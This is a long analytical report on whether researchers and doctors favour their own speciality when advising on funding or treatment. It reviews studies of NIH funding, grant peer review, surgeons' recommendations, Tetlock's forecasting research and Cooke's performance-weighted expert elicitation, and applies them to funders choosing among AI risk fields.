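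### Why a mismatch need not be a mistake

Comparisons of research funding with disease burden are weaker evidence about good spending than they seem, because burden measures the size of a problem rather than the value of additional research on it.

In the toy model from earlier, the value of the next dollar is *S*/*x*, the size of the problem divided by current spending. A funder does best by making that ratio the same for every disease, which means spending in proportion to *S*. Budgets proportional to disease burden would therefore be ideal if returns were logarithmic and progress were equally easy on every disease.

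If returns instead fall faster, so that the next dollar is worth *S*/*x*^1.8, the ideal budget rises with *S*^(1/1.8). This is an elasticity of about 0.55, the slope that Ballreich and colleagues found. Nobody knows how fast returns to medical research fall, so the slope alone doesn't show that the NIH spends too little on the most burdensome diseases.

Diseases also differ in how much harm they do to each person. In *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research*, Wang (2026) criticises the principle that each disease should get research money in proportion to the suffering it causes. Back and neck pain made up 3.37% of the world's DALYs in 2019, and malaria and tuberculosis together made up 3.8%. The principle would give the two pairs nearly equal funding if they were equally tractable, but someone who puts extra weight on helping the worst off would give more to malaria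 and tuberculosis. Wang adds a separate reason to depart from proportional spending, which is that some research is feasible but very expensive.

HIV/AIDS shows that current burden can be a misleading guide to whether research on a disease is overfunded. Nimgaonkar, Mughal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding*, note that US deaths from the disease fell from 45,000 in 1995 to 7,000 in 2013, largely because of drugs developed through heavy research spending. A successful programme looks overfunded afterwards because it has reduced the burden that justified its budget. The US figures also leave out the many people with HIV in other countries.

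Assigning research spending to particular diseases is also difficult. Carter and Gevorkian point out that work on HIV drugs helped lead to treatments for hepatitis C, although the NIH would have counted the money under HIV. The 46 diseases in Ballreich and colleagues' data account for only 60% of the NIH's budget, and much basic research doesn't belong to any one disease. In the older data that Gillum and colleagues used, NIH institutes could count the same trial under several diseases.

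Defenders of the NIH often answer that it funds the most promising science. Ballreich and colleagues reply that the chances of a breakthrough in one disease relative to another should change over time, yet funding has been stable. They find it hard to believe that these relative chances were so similar in 2019 to what they were 11 or more years before.

This reply is good but incomplete, because past funding creates some of the opportunity. A disease that has been well funded for decades has more trained researchers, better laboratory models and more patients enrolled in studies, so the next grant may achieve more there than in a neglected field. But a neglected field could just as well have easy discoveries that nobody has funded. Researchers would have to measure what extra money achieves to tell which effect is larger.

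Nimgaonkar and colleagues compared the NIH's total spending on each of 38 groups of diseases from 2006 to 2017 with the change in that group's burden over the same years. They found no significant relationship. But research can take much longer than that to reach patients, and burden also depends on things like the supply of opioids, so the result is little help in deciding where to spend additional money.

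### What researchers ask for

Specialists have a motive to keep the budget as it is. Ballreich and colleagues suggest that the budget may be stable mainly because NIH staff and academic researchers have spent years building expertise in particular diseases and may argue for continued funding. This is the closest anyone in this literature comes to blaming specialists, but it is a guess, because their data don't cover what researchers said or whether Congress listened.

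The lobbying studies don't measure specialists' advocacy separately from patients'. Nearly all of the 52 organisations that Hegde and Sampat list are charities and patients' associations, but two, the Kennedy Krieger Institute and the Schepens Eye Research Institute, do research themselves. Many disease charities also fund scientists. The patients' figures therefore probably include some advocacy by specialists, but the amount is unknown.

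Orthopaedics researchers at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center compared disease burden with federal funding for 60 conditions and concluded that their own field gets too little. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Despite prevalence, arthritis, neck and back pain receive few research dollars* (2024), low back pain received 14% of its predicted funding and neck pain less than 1%. The Cleveland Clinic's *Musculoskeletal Disease Causes Most Disability, Healthcare Spending in U.S.* (2022) publicised a similar call from the clinic's own researchers.

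The orthopaedists stood to gain from more orthopaedic funding, but they were right that low back pain and neck pain are underfunded relative to their burden. A National Academies committee looking at drug development for all diseases made its own comparison for 2021 and found the same. It is less clear whether more money would do much good, since the committee points out that pain is subjective and often has no known cause, which makes it hard to study.

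Specialists don't always put their own field first, either. Researchers from two neurology departments helped write the 2011 study. Its main analysis found stroke and epilepsy underfunded, but the paper gave the most prominence to depression, injuries and COPD.

Nimgaonkar and colleagues found that mental, neurological and addictive disorders tended to improve less for the money spent than other diseases did, although the difference could well have been due to chance. A sceptical funder might conclude that research on these disorders is a poor investment. The researchers accept that psychiatric disorders may be harder to improve, but suggest that funding on the scale of HIV/AIDS might have brought better results. Both readings fit the data, but the second supports more psychiatric research, and several of the researchers work in psychiatry or at the National Institute of Mental Health.

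A handful of published examples can't show how common this is. Researchers whose disease already gets more than its share have little reason to publish a comparison that shows it, so complaints of underfunding will outnumber admissions of overfunding even if every author is honest. To measure own-field bias, a study would have to ask specialists in many diseases to rate the same list, including their own, and compare their answers with an independent estimate of what more research would achieve, and none of the NIH studies did this.

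## Do reviewers and doctors favour their own speciality?

After Congress divides the NIH's money among its institutes, committees of scientists score individual applications. These scores are better evidence about own-field bias than the budgets, because researchers can find out who judged each application and how good the work turned out to be. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The NIH seems to do slightly better with these reviewers than it would with neutral ones.

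### How Li told bias from expertise

Each NIH committee covers one theme, such as "Clinical Neuroplasticity and Neurotransmitters", and reviews 40 to 80 applications at a meeting. Up to three members give a first opinion on each application, the committee discusses the stronger ones, and everyone votes. The NIH then funds applications almost strictly in order of score until the money runs out. Members can still favour their own speciality within the committee's theme. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), a draft of the same paper, quotes a reviewer who specialised in neurotoxicology: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science".

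Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that reviewed them, and counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Related applicants may have deserved to win more grants, so Li also needed a measure of quality that covered the rejected applications. The NIH expects so much preliminary work that researchers often publish the research even if they don't get the grant. Li therefore matched the title of each application to articles that the applicant published too soon afterwards for the grant to have affected them, and counted how often other scientists cited those articles.

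Scientists tend to cite good work, so an applicant whom several reviewers have cited is probably better than average in ways that a citation count misses. To address this, Li compared applicants cited by "permanent" committee members, who serve four-year terms, with applicants cited by temporary members, who come in as needed. The two groups of reviewers have similar scientific records, but the permanent members have more influence. Suppose that, at the same meeting, one applicant has been cited by two permanent members and another by two temporary members. If such applicants are equally good on average, the first can only do better because of the reviewers' influence. The applicants do seem to be about equally good. Among those whom just one reviewer had cited, the average quality score was 11.4 citations if that reviewer was permanent and 10.3 if temporary, a gap that could well be chance.

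Bias and expertise should affect these applicants differently. A biased reviewer helps everyone in the area, whether their work is good or bad. A well-informed reviewer helps the strong applicants and hurts the weak ones. With made-up chances of winning a grant, the possibilities look like this:

| Permanent members related to the applicant | Strong applicant | Weak applicant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% |
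| One, better informed but unbiased | 35% | 5% |
| One, biased but no better informed | 35% | 15% |
| One, both biased and better informed | 40% | 10% |

In the last row, the weak applicant does no worse than with an ignorant committee, because the reviewer's bias cancels their knowledge. Li's results seem to have been close to this. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, summarise them as showing that committees with related permanent members were better at spotting good applications but no better at spotting bad ones.

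The bias was fairly small. In the 2013 draft, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, which would turn a 20% chance into about 20.6%. Raising the quality of the application by a quarter of a standard deviation had the same effect. Li held the total number of related reviewers constant, so the 3.1% is the effect of replacing a related temporary member with a related permanent one. Having a related reviewer rather than none could have a larger effect.

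The estimated effect of expertise was larger but varied more between versions of the paper. Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), which describes the working paper, reports that a related permanent member made the committee over 50% more sensitive to quality. A 2015 version put the gain at 30%. The estimated overall benefit hardly changed. In the draft, treating related applicants as if they were unrelated would have lowered the quality of NIH-funded research by 2–3%, and the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives about 3% for the published paper.

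That 3% should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, Li measured quality by citations, and most citations of a paper come from people who work on similar things. If the researchers in an area all overrate it, they will also cite one another's papers, making the area's projects look good. Li's method can detect a reviewer who favours weak work within an area, but not a shared tendency among researchers to overrate their area. Second, the figure leaves out any effect on who applies. Li told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority or a rural institution might decide not to enter a field that looks clubby.

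### Why a biased adviser can still be useful

Li's draft includes a model of why a committee would listen to a reviewer it knows is biased. The committee can fund an application of unknown quality *Q*, or keep the money for something else worth *U*. The reviewer can judge *Q* better than the committee can, but gets a private benefit *B* if the money goes to the reviewer's own area. The reviewer therefore recommends any application with an expected quality above *U* − *B*, but the committee wants only those above *U*. The committee knows this, and follows the advice as long as the recommended applications are better than *U* on average.

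Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, *U* is 6, and the reviewer can see quality exactly. An unbiased reviewer recommends everything above 6, and the recommended applications average 8. With *B* = 1, the reviewer recommends everything above 5, and the average falls to 7.5. In general, the average is 8 − *B*/2, which falls to 6 when *B* = 4. If *B* is larger, the committee should ignore the reviewer.

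The loss from bias rises with the square of the bias. Averaged over all applications, the committee gains 0.8 − *B*²/20 from following the advice, compared with keeping its money for other things. This is 0.8 for an unbiased reviewer, 0.75 when *B* = 1, 0.6 when *B* = 2 and nothing when *B* = 4. Slightly biased advice is nearly as good as unbiased advice because the extra applications that get through are only just below the standard. This makes Li's result less surprising. It also means that a funder loses much more by missing a large bias than by tolerating a small one.

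### Reviewers who mark their own area down

In the most careful experiment on this question, specialists rated work close to their own more harshly. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, used part of a real grant competition at an American medical school, which drew 150 short proposals for research on endocrine diseases (those involving hormones). The researchers recruited 142 of the school's faculty as evaluators, only some of whom worked on these diseases, and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each. The evaluators worked alone, and evaluators and applicants didn't know each other's identities.

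The researchers measured how close each evaluator was to each proposal by comparing the standard medical keywords for the proposal with those for the evaluator's publications. Evaluators scored the proposals closest to their own work about one point out of 10 lower than the most distant ones. In the strictest analysis, which allows for some evaluators being more generous than others, the difference was 0.86 points, with an uncertainty range of roughly 0.2 to 1.5. Evaluators who had never published on endocrine disease also gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. If the school had used only the closest evaluator for each proposal, the average proposal would have moved more than 30 places in the ranking of 150.

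Boudreau and colleagues think the closest experts give lower scores because they notice more flaws. Evaluators might instead mark down people who compete with them for money and attention. The researchers argue that such rivals would be especially harsh on the very closest proposals, whereas the scores fell steadily with closeness. They also didn't find that the effect depended on an evaluator's seniority. But they could run that test on only 689 of the 2,130 scores, and the margin of error is so wide that the effect could be almost absent among senior evaluators. The experiment didn't measure how good the proposals were, so the low scores could come from better knowledge, bias against competitors, or both.

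Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, found the same pattern in ordinary grant review, where reviewers know who the applicant is. They analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications. Each reviewer scored the application from 1 to 5 and rated their own expertise on its topic. The most expert reviewers gave scores 0.84 points worse than the least expert, a difference of nearly one standard deviation. The study was observational, and people who are sure of their expertise may also be harsh by temperament. Nearly all of the reviewers considered themselves fairly expert, so the study provides little evidence about outsiders.

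But expertise explained only 2–3% of the variation in scores, and two reviewers' scores for the same application were only weakly correlated (0.23). If a funder consults one or two specialists, which ones respond may matter more than how close they are to the topic.

### What could reconcile these results

Li found that closeness helps an applicant, while Boudreau and colleagues and Gallo and colleagues found that it hurts. This difference can't be due only to whether reviewers knew the applicants' names, because Gallo's reviewers knew them and were still harsher on topics they knew well. Knowing the names may still have led Li's NIH reviewers to help people they knew, which the evaluators in Boudreau's experiment couldn't do.

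A better explanation is that the researchers measured different kinds of closeness. People usually cite work they have found useful, whereas shared keywords show only that two people study similar things, and they may belong to rival schools that think little of each other. Li's reviewers may have been favouring their intellectual allies rather than their topic. A technical safety researcher could likewise be generous to one approach to AI safety and harsh on another, and an outsider who sees both as "technical safety" would struggle to predict the scores.

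The NIH also decides by committee. It destroys the individual scores after each meeting, so Li could see only the final result. In a discussion, a specialist who can answer every objection to an application may help it more than an outsider who rates it slightly higher but can't answer them.

Franzoni and colleagues analysed 16,636 scores that reviewers gave to 5,769 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder of medical research, between 2012 and 2018. The reviewers knew the applicants' names and submitted their scores before any discussion. Franzoni and colleagues measured how close each application was to the reviewer's own work by comparing its text with the reviewer's past publications, and counted the closest quarter of pairs as expert reviews. The experts were slightly more generous. When scores were ranked into fifths, with 1 as the best, expert reviews averaged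 2.85 and the rest averaged 3.01.

This agrees with Li rather than Gallo, although there was no committee discussion and the measure was based on topic. One remaining difference is how much the applications competed with each other. Gallo's reviewers usually saw a single application, submitted on its own to a programme with no formal budget limit. The Danish reviewers sat on standing committees and compared many applications, about a sixth of which would be funded. Specialists may be candid about the flaws of one proposal but become protective when a good score for someone else's area means less money for their own. This is a guess, since nobody has varied only the competition, but most AI risk funders, like the Danish foundation, choose among many applications for limited money.

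In the Danish data, the experts, though more generous, were the only reviewers whose scores detectably predicted how well funded projects did. When an expert's score was one fifth worse, the project later produced about 20% fewer publications and 44% fewer citations after adjusting for the field. Experts were more accurate than other reviewers when they gave a bad score but less accurate when they gave a top one, because many of those projects did poorly. Having published in *Science* or *Nature* didn't make a reviewer's scores any more predictive.

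This suggests that funders can believe specialists who harshly criticise work in their own field, but should be more careful when specialists are enthusiastic about it. The evidence isn't decisive, because the foundation didn't assign reviewers at random and the researchers could observe results only for projects that won funding. Their correction for this assumes that a reviewer's workload affects which applications win but is unrelated to the applications' quality. They also couldn't tell whether the experts were deliberately promoting their area or sincerely overestimating it.

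Asking more specialists doesn't necessarily help. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. Experts whom funders had picked for a particular application disagreed with one another slightly more than general panel members did, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the disagreement, and most of it seemed to come from the applications or from the ordinary inconsistency of human judgement.

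A study of disagreement between reviewers can't detect a bias that the whole panel shares, so it can't show that own-field bias is rare. If every reviewer of a technical safety proposal overrates technical safety by two points, the bias creates no disagreement among them, and averaging their scores won't remove it.

### Surgeons, radiologists and their own treatments

Doctors offer a closer comparison with priority claims, because they often have to say which of two treatments is better when they provide only one of them. Fowler, McNaughton Collins and colleagues (2000), in *Comparison of Recommendations by Urologists and Radiation Oncologists for Treatment of Clinically Localized Prostate Cancer*, surveyed 504 American urologists, who operate on the prostate, and 559 radiation oncologists. For men with a moderately aggressive cancer that hadn't spread and more than ten years left to live,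 93% of the urologists preferred surgery, while 72% of the radiation oncologists thought surgery and radiation were equally good.

Both groups had access to the same research, and they can't both be right. The survey doesn't show which of them was wrong, or why. Surgeons may favour surgery because they see their own successes at first hand and hear less about other people's, or because young doctors who believe in surgery are more likely to become surgeons. Most of the radiation oncologists made only the modest claim that their treatment was equally good. But if the urologists were right, even that overestimated radiation, so specialists who rate their own field level with its rivals may be biased too.

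Speciality also seems to affect official advice. *Author's Specialty and Conflicts of Interest Contribute to Conflicting Guidelines for Screening Mammography* (Norris, Burda and colleagues, 2012) compared 12 guidelines, by a total of 178 authors, on whether women in their forties should have routine breast X-rays. Eight guidelines recommended routine screening, and five of those had a radiologist among their authors. None of the other four had one. Primary care doctors made up 38% of the authors on the panels that recommended screening and 90% on those that didn't.

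With only 12 guidelines, the pattern for radiologists could be luck. If radiologists had no influence, all five guidelines that included one would still be among the eight about 7% of the time. The pattern could also arise because organisations that already favour screening invite more radiologists to write their guidelines.

### What happens when specialists admit their bias

Some surgeons tell patients that surgeons tend to favour surgery. This is meant to make patients discount the advice or ask someone else. *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* (Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel, 2016) describes two studies in which patients responded differently.

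One study used recordings of 219 men with prostate cancer talking to their surgeons at four veterans' hospitals. Surgeons acknowledged their bias to 35 of the men, and 25 of those (71%) chose surgery. Of the other 184, 47 (26%) chose surgery, according to University of Utah Health's *when doctors admit bias patients are more likely trust them* (2016).

The disclosure probably didn't cause most of that gap. Sah and colleagues found that surgeons who admitted their bias recommended surgery more strongly, as did surgeons who mentioned that the patient could see another kind of specialist. Perhaps they felt they had been fair and were therefore free to push harder. Or perhaps they were more likely to raise these points with men who were good candidates for surgery.

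The second study was a randomised experiment, which rules out both explanations. Some participants heard a surgeon say, "Remember, I am a surgeon, so I know more about surgery than radiation." Fierce Healthcare's *Doc specialty can create potential for bias, result in poor decision-making* reports that 74% of them leaned towards surgery, compared with 64.7% of the control group. The difference is much smaller than in the hospitals, but the disclosure still increased the preference for surgery instead of reducing it. Patients seem to have taken the admission as a sign of honesty.

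The wording may have contributed to this. A surgeon who claims to know more about surgery than radiation admits a bias but also reminds the patient of their expertise. "I get paid if you choose surgery" might have had a different effect, but most specialists who declare an interest will use wording closer to the surgeon's. Funders who ask their advisers to declare conflicts of interest (a later section covers the rules at AI risk funders) can't assume that they will then discount the advice by the right amount, or even trust it less.

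### From single projects to whole fields

Li's reviewers knew more about applications in their own area, and this slightly outweighed their bias. The trade-off may be worse for a funder choosing between fields. In Li's model, everyone knows *U*, the value of spending the money on something else. For the foundation with $10 million, *U* is the value of governance or biosecurity work, where the technical safety researcher has no special knowledge to offset any bias.

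Harshness towards individual proposals doesn't necessarily carry over to the field as a whole either. A governance researcher can reject nine proposals out of ten and still believe that governance needs far more money, because more money might attract better proposals. The low scores in Boudreau's experiment are therefore compatible with specialists claiming high priority for their field. The evaluators did have to score each proposal's likely impact on patients, care or research, and not just its technical quality, so the specialists weren't especially impressed by the importance of work in their own area. But every proposal was about endocrine disease, so nobody had to say whether the money would do more good in cancer research. Boudreau and colleagues also note that their evaluators, all medical researchers, differed in expertise about as much as researchers in neighbouring subfields do,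 and less than researchers in separate disciplines.

If a foundation ranks technical and governance proposals in one list, governance can lose funding because its reviewers score harshly, even if they all believe governance should come first.

The prostate survey is the closest match to the funder's problem, since each doctor compared their own speciality with a rival one. The gap there was also the widest, which fits the idea that specialists are more partial about a whole field than about the individual projects in it. But researchers can eventually settle which treatment is better by assigning patients to one or the other and seeing who lives longer, while there is no such test for claims about which field should get priority.

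## How accurate are experts when asked for probabilities?

No trial can show which field deserves the next $10 million, but specialists make predictions that can be checked, and researchers have checked tens of thousands of them. A funder can use the results to judge how far to trust experts' probabilities in general. The results also give a few hints about whether experts favour their own subject.

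### Too sure or too high

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, gives an example with two imaginary weather forecasters, who each state the chance of rain for 1,000 days. Six of the ten groups of days look like this:

| Stated chance of rain | Days in group | Days it rained, forecaster 1 | Days it rained, forecaster 2 |
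|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| 25% | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| 45% | 100 | 45 | 0 |
| 55% | 100 | 55 | 100 |
| 75% | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 100 |

A specialist can know which risks are more likely than others and still give probabilities that are badly off. In an example with two rain forecasters, forecaster 1 is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it rains as often as their probabilities imply. Forecaster 2 isn't, because it rains every time they put the chance at 55%. But forecaster 2 separates wet days from dry ones perfectly and does better on the quadratic score, a standard measure of accuracy (0.835 against 0.665, where 1 is perfect).

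Poor calibration can mean that an expert is too sure or that their estimates are too high. Suppose a biosecurity researcher gives a 90% range for each of ten quantities, such as the number of laboratory accidents next year. About nine of the true values should fall inside the ranges. If five fall outside, some above and some below, the researcher's ranges were too narrow, which is overconfidence. If all five fall below, the researcher has overstated the numbers. Only overstatement can be own-field bias, and only where a higher number makes the field look more important. Overconfidence makes a funder too sure, but doesn't by itself favour any field.

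### Political experts inside and outside their own area

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question offered three outcomes, such as whether a government would lose power, keep it or strengthen its position, and the experts said how likely each one was. Tetlock asked them about subjects inside and outside their own area, so he could compare specialists with well-informed people from other specialities. He had 82,361 forecasts by 2003, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. (*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) puts the number at about 29,000, probably because it counts each set of three probabilities once.)

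The experts barely did better than someone who calls all three outcomes equally likely, and they were no more accurate in their own area than outside it. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins summarises the book as showing that expertise raises confidence more than accuracy. Simple rules, such as assuming that the recent past will continue, beat the experts. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts, so some knowledge of politics evidently helped a great deal. Specialising in the country or topic added little to that.

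The book also contains some evidence of overstatement. According to a summary by the investment research site CXO Advisory, forecasters overestimated the probability of change, and specialists did this more than people forecasting outside their area. Specialists also overpredicted rare events more. Because the outcomes are known, these errors can't be excused by saying that specialists had better information. The pattern resembles own-field bias, because someone who studies a country's politics may have more to say if upheaval is coming. But some of the changes were improvements, so expecting change isn't the same as exaggerating a problem.

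The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the comparison was unfair to the experts. He argued on Econlib (2007) that Tetlock avoided "dumb questions" that any specialist would get right, which made the test "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps", the "chimps" being imaginary forecasters who rate every outcome equally likely. Because the questions offered only three sensible options, a chimp couldn't predict anything absurd. Caplan had also argued on Econlib (2005) that experts who are overconfident about controversial questions may still be reliable about their field's core findings. That is a fair defence of experts in general, but it applies less to specialists' claims about priorities, which are nearly always controversial. Collins accepts much of the criticism but replies that the experts should be compared with the simple statistical rule, which also beat them.

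Tetlock called people who explain everything with one big idea "hedgehogs" and people who draw on many ideas "foxes". The foxes were more accurate, but the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because the hedgehogs had different big ideas and their mistakes partly cancelled out. Tschoegl and Armstrong recommend consulting both an optimistic hedgehog and a pessimistic one. A funder who asks ten technical safety researchers about the value of technical safety may hear only from hedgehogs who lean the same way.

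### Weighting experts by their record

If experts differ in accuracy, a funder could test them first and give more weight to those who do well. In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for this that he calls the classical model. Analysts have used it for volcanoes, nuclear safety and melting ice sheets.

The experts first answer "seed questions" from their field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low number that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high number that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers create four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

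The calibration score measures how well the actual shares match. With *N* questions, an actual share *s* in each bin and an expected share *p*, the analyst calculates

*T* = 2*N* × the sum over the four bins of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

and looks up how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance (using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom). That probability is the score, so 1 is the best possible and 0 the worst.

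The information score is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst sets a scale just wide enough to include every expert's numbers and the true value, plus a margin. An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide this scale into four bins. If *p* is the probability the expert gives a bin and *r* is the bin's share of the scale, the score is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*r*) over the bins, averaged over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 40 and 60 scores 0.56, while one who answers 30, 40 and 50, a range half as wide, scores 1.15.

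An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Here are four invented specialists who each answer ten seed questions:

| Specialist | True answers in each bin, lowest to highest | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cautious | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 57% |
| B, more precise | 2, 4, 4, 0 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 41% |
| C, overstates | 3, 6, 1, 0 | 0.011 | 1.2 | 1.5% |
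| D, overconfident | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.8 | 0.4% |

B's narrower ranges nearly make up for worse calibration, but D's can't, because calibration scores vary much more than information scores. The analyst then drops everyone below a minimum calibration score, chosen so that the combined forecast does best on the seed questions. If that removes C and D, the final forecast is an average of A's and B's probabilities, weighted 58% and 42%.

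The score measures how wrong an expert is but ignores the direction, which is awkward for a funder worried about own-field bias. Nine of the ten true answers were below C's median, but C would get the same score if nine had been above it. To look for own-field bias, an analyst would have to go back to the bins and include seed questions on which a high answer makes the field look more important.

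### The dispute over whether the weights help

Cooke's weights for experts beat equal weights in 44 of his first 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used Cooke's own scoring formula and the same seed questions that had set the weights. To test the weights on new questions, Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and tested them on the missing question. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck.

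Cooke replied that this test is biased against his method, and he has a point. Suppose one forecaster always gives heads an 80% chance, another always gives it 20%, and a coin lands heads five times and tails five times. The two forecasters deserve equal weight, which gives a correct combined forecast of 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first forecaster gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined chance of heads rises to 68%. The analyst then tests that forecast on the missing tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error, so the method looks bad whichever toss is removed.

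Cooke instead used half of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the other half to test them, and his method won 20 of 26 comparisons. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) used 80% of the questions to set the weights, and the method won in 26 of 33 newer studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this to 49 studies, and the method won in 42. Cooke is a specialist judging his own method, but the data are public.

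Cooke's weights do have an advantage over equal weights, but it is narrower than the count of wins implies. On new questions, the equally weighted forecasts were slightly better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43 for Cooke's weights. Cooke's weights did better overall because their forecasts were more precise. A funder who is mainly worried about false certainty could reasonably prefer equal weights.

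Much of the benefit also comes from asking experts for ranges. The usual shortcut, averaging everyone's best guess, had a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted forecasts and 1.46 times that of forecasts that combined the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Equal weighting therefore had an error only about 13% larger than performance weighting, and a funder can use it without seed questions. Performance weighting probably matters more when some advisers are poor. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used language models as the experts and found that equal weights did well until unreliable models joined the panel.

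Cooke and colleagues also found that about three-quarters of 530 experts were so poorly calibrated that a well-calibrated expert would do as badly by chance less than 5% of the time. To test whether the differences between experts were just luck, they shuffled the answers among each panel's members 1,000 times. Luck alone would put the real panel's average calibration in the top 5% of shuffles in two or three of the 49 studies, but it landed there in 20.

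Critics say most studies use too few seed questions to judge any one person. Ten is a common number, but *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. In *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2022) agrees that ten questions reveal only large differences, but replies that differences within a panel are usually large.

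Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, raises a newer objection that matters more for AI. The paper shows that the calibration score is too harsh when the seed questions are related, because one surprise can make many answers wrong at once. In three studies on subjects such as political violence and oil markets, 18 to 21 seed questions gave only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number gives no more information than about 15 unrelated ones.

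Most seed questions about AI would depend on how fast AI improves. If progress were unexpectedly slow for a year, every specialist who had expected rapid progress would have answered too high, and they would seem to share a bias. The same people might look too cautious if progress that year were unexpectedly fast.

### Climate damage: which discipline was biased?

Cooke's method needs questions with known answers. Without them, a funder may see only that two groups of experts disagree. For *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus interviewed 19 social and natural scientists about how much global warming would cost the world economy. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as those of mainstream economists.

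Natural scientists could have overstated the damage because they study the systems that warming would harm. People who worry about nature may also be more likely to become ecologists. But economists study how people adapt to scarcity and changing prices, so they could equally have overstated how much adaptation would limit the harm. Own-field bias would raise the natural scientists' estimates and lower the economists', and we can't tell from the gap alone how much of either happened.

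Some evidence counts against the economists. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) objects that their estimates typically assume no climate tipping point, such as the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, will occur before 2100. Nordhaus later justified leaving tipping points out of his damage estimates by citing a paper that had concluded several could reach their critical point this century.

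In later surveys, economists' views also moved closer to those of natural scientists. In 2015, the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University, surveyed economists who had published on climate change in leading journals. Sustainable Brands' *Economists Say Climate Impacts Will Be Worse Than Previously Believed* reported that these economists expected 3°C of warming to cost roughly 10% of global GDP, far more than in older surveys. The 738 economists in a larger survey by the Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) widely agreed that reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century was likely to be worth the cost.

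This doesn't prove that the economists of 1994 were biased, because the later surveys covered different people. The economists surveyed in 2015 had all chosen to work on climate change, so selection could have raised their estimates. Only 34% of those invited to the 2021 survey responded. Published damage estimates have stayed lower. *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change* (Nordhaus and Moffat, 2017) reviewed 36 estimates from 27 studies and estimated a loss of about 2% of income for 3°C of warming. If those studies leave out tipping points, though, their agreement is weak evidence about the worst outcomes.

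Discarding the most extreme answers doesn't solve the funder's problem, because it can change the decision. *Climate Change Policy* notes that studies which allowed for this kind of uncertainty typically justified larger cuts in emissions. In 1994, the extreme answers discarded would also have come mostly from one discipline.

### Why a good record may not carry over to priority claims

Analysts can score only questions that resolve fairly soon, but claims about priorities often concern events that are rare or decades away. Suppose a specialist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade at 5% and an outsider puts it at 1%. If no catastrophe happens, the outsider gave that outcome a 99% chance and the specialist gave it 95%, so the evidence favours the outsider only slightly, by a factor of 1.04. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, covered in the next section, put questions like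 this to specialists and superforecasters.

Forecasts of slow changes are also hard to score. *Long range subjective probability* returned to questions Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and which countries would have nuclear weapons. The researchers couldn't fully score the answers until 2022.

A funder could use short-run questions as a substitute and hope that people who forecast those well also forecast other things well. According to CXO Advisory, Tetlock's forecasters who did well on short-term questions also did well on longer-term ones and outside their own area. But Tetlock said in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, that researchers still disagree about how far calibration training carries over from one subject to another. Cooke and colleagues accept that their results might not extend to the questions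 a client cares about if experts' scores depend on something peculiar to the seed questions.

Seed questions are also poor at catching deliberate exaggeration. A governance researcher who wants more money for governance has good reason to answer them honestly, because the funder will check those answers. Doing well on them gives the researcher's other answers a high weight, and the researcher can then exaggerate on a question where nobody will be able to check the answer.

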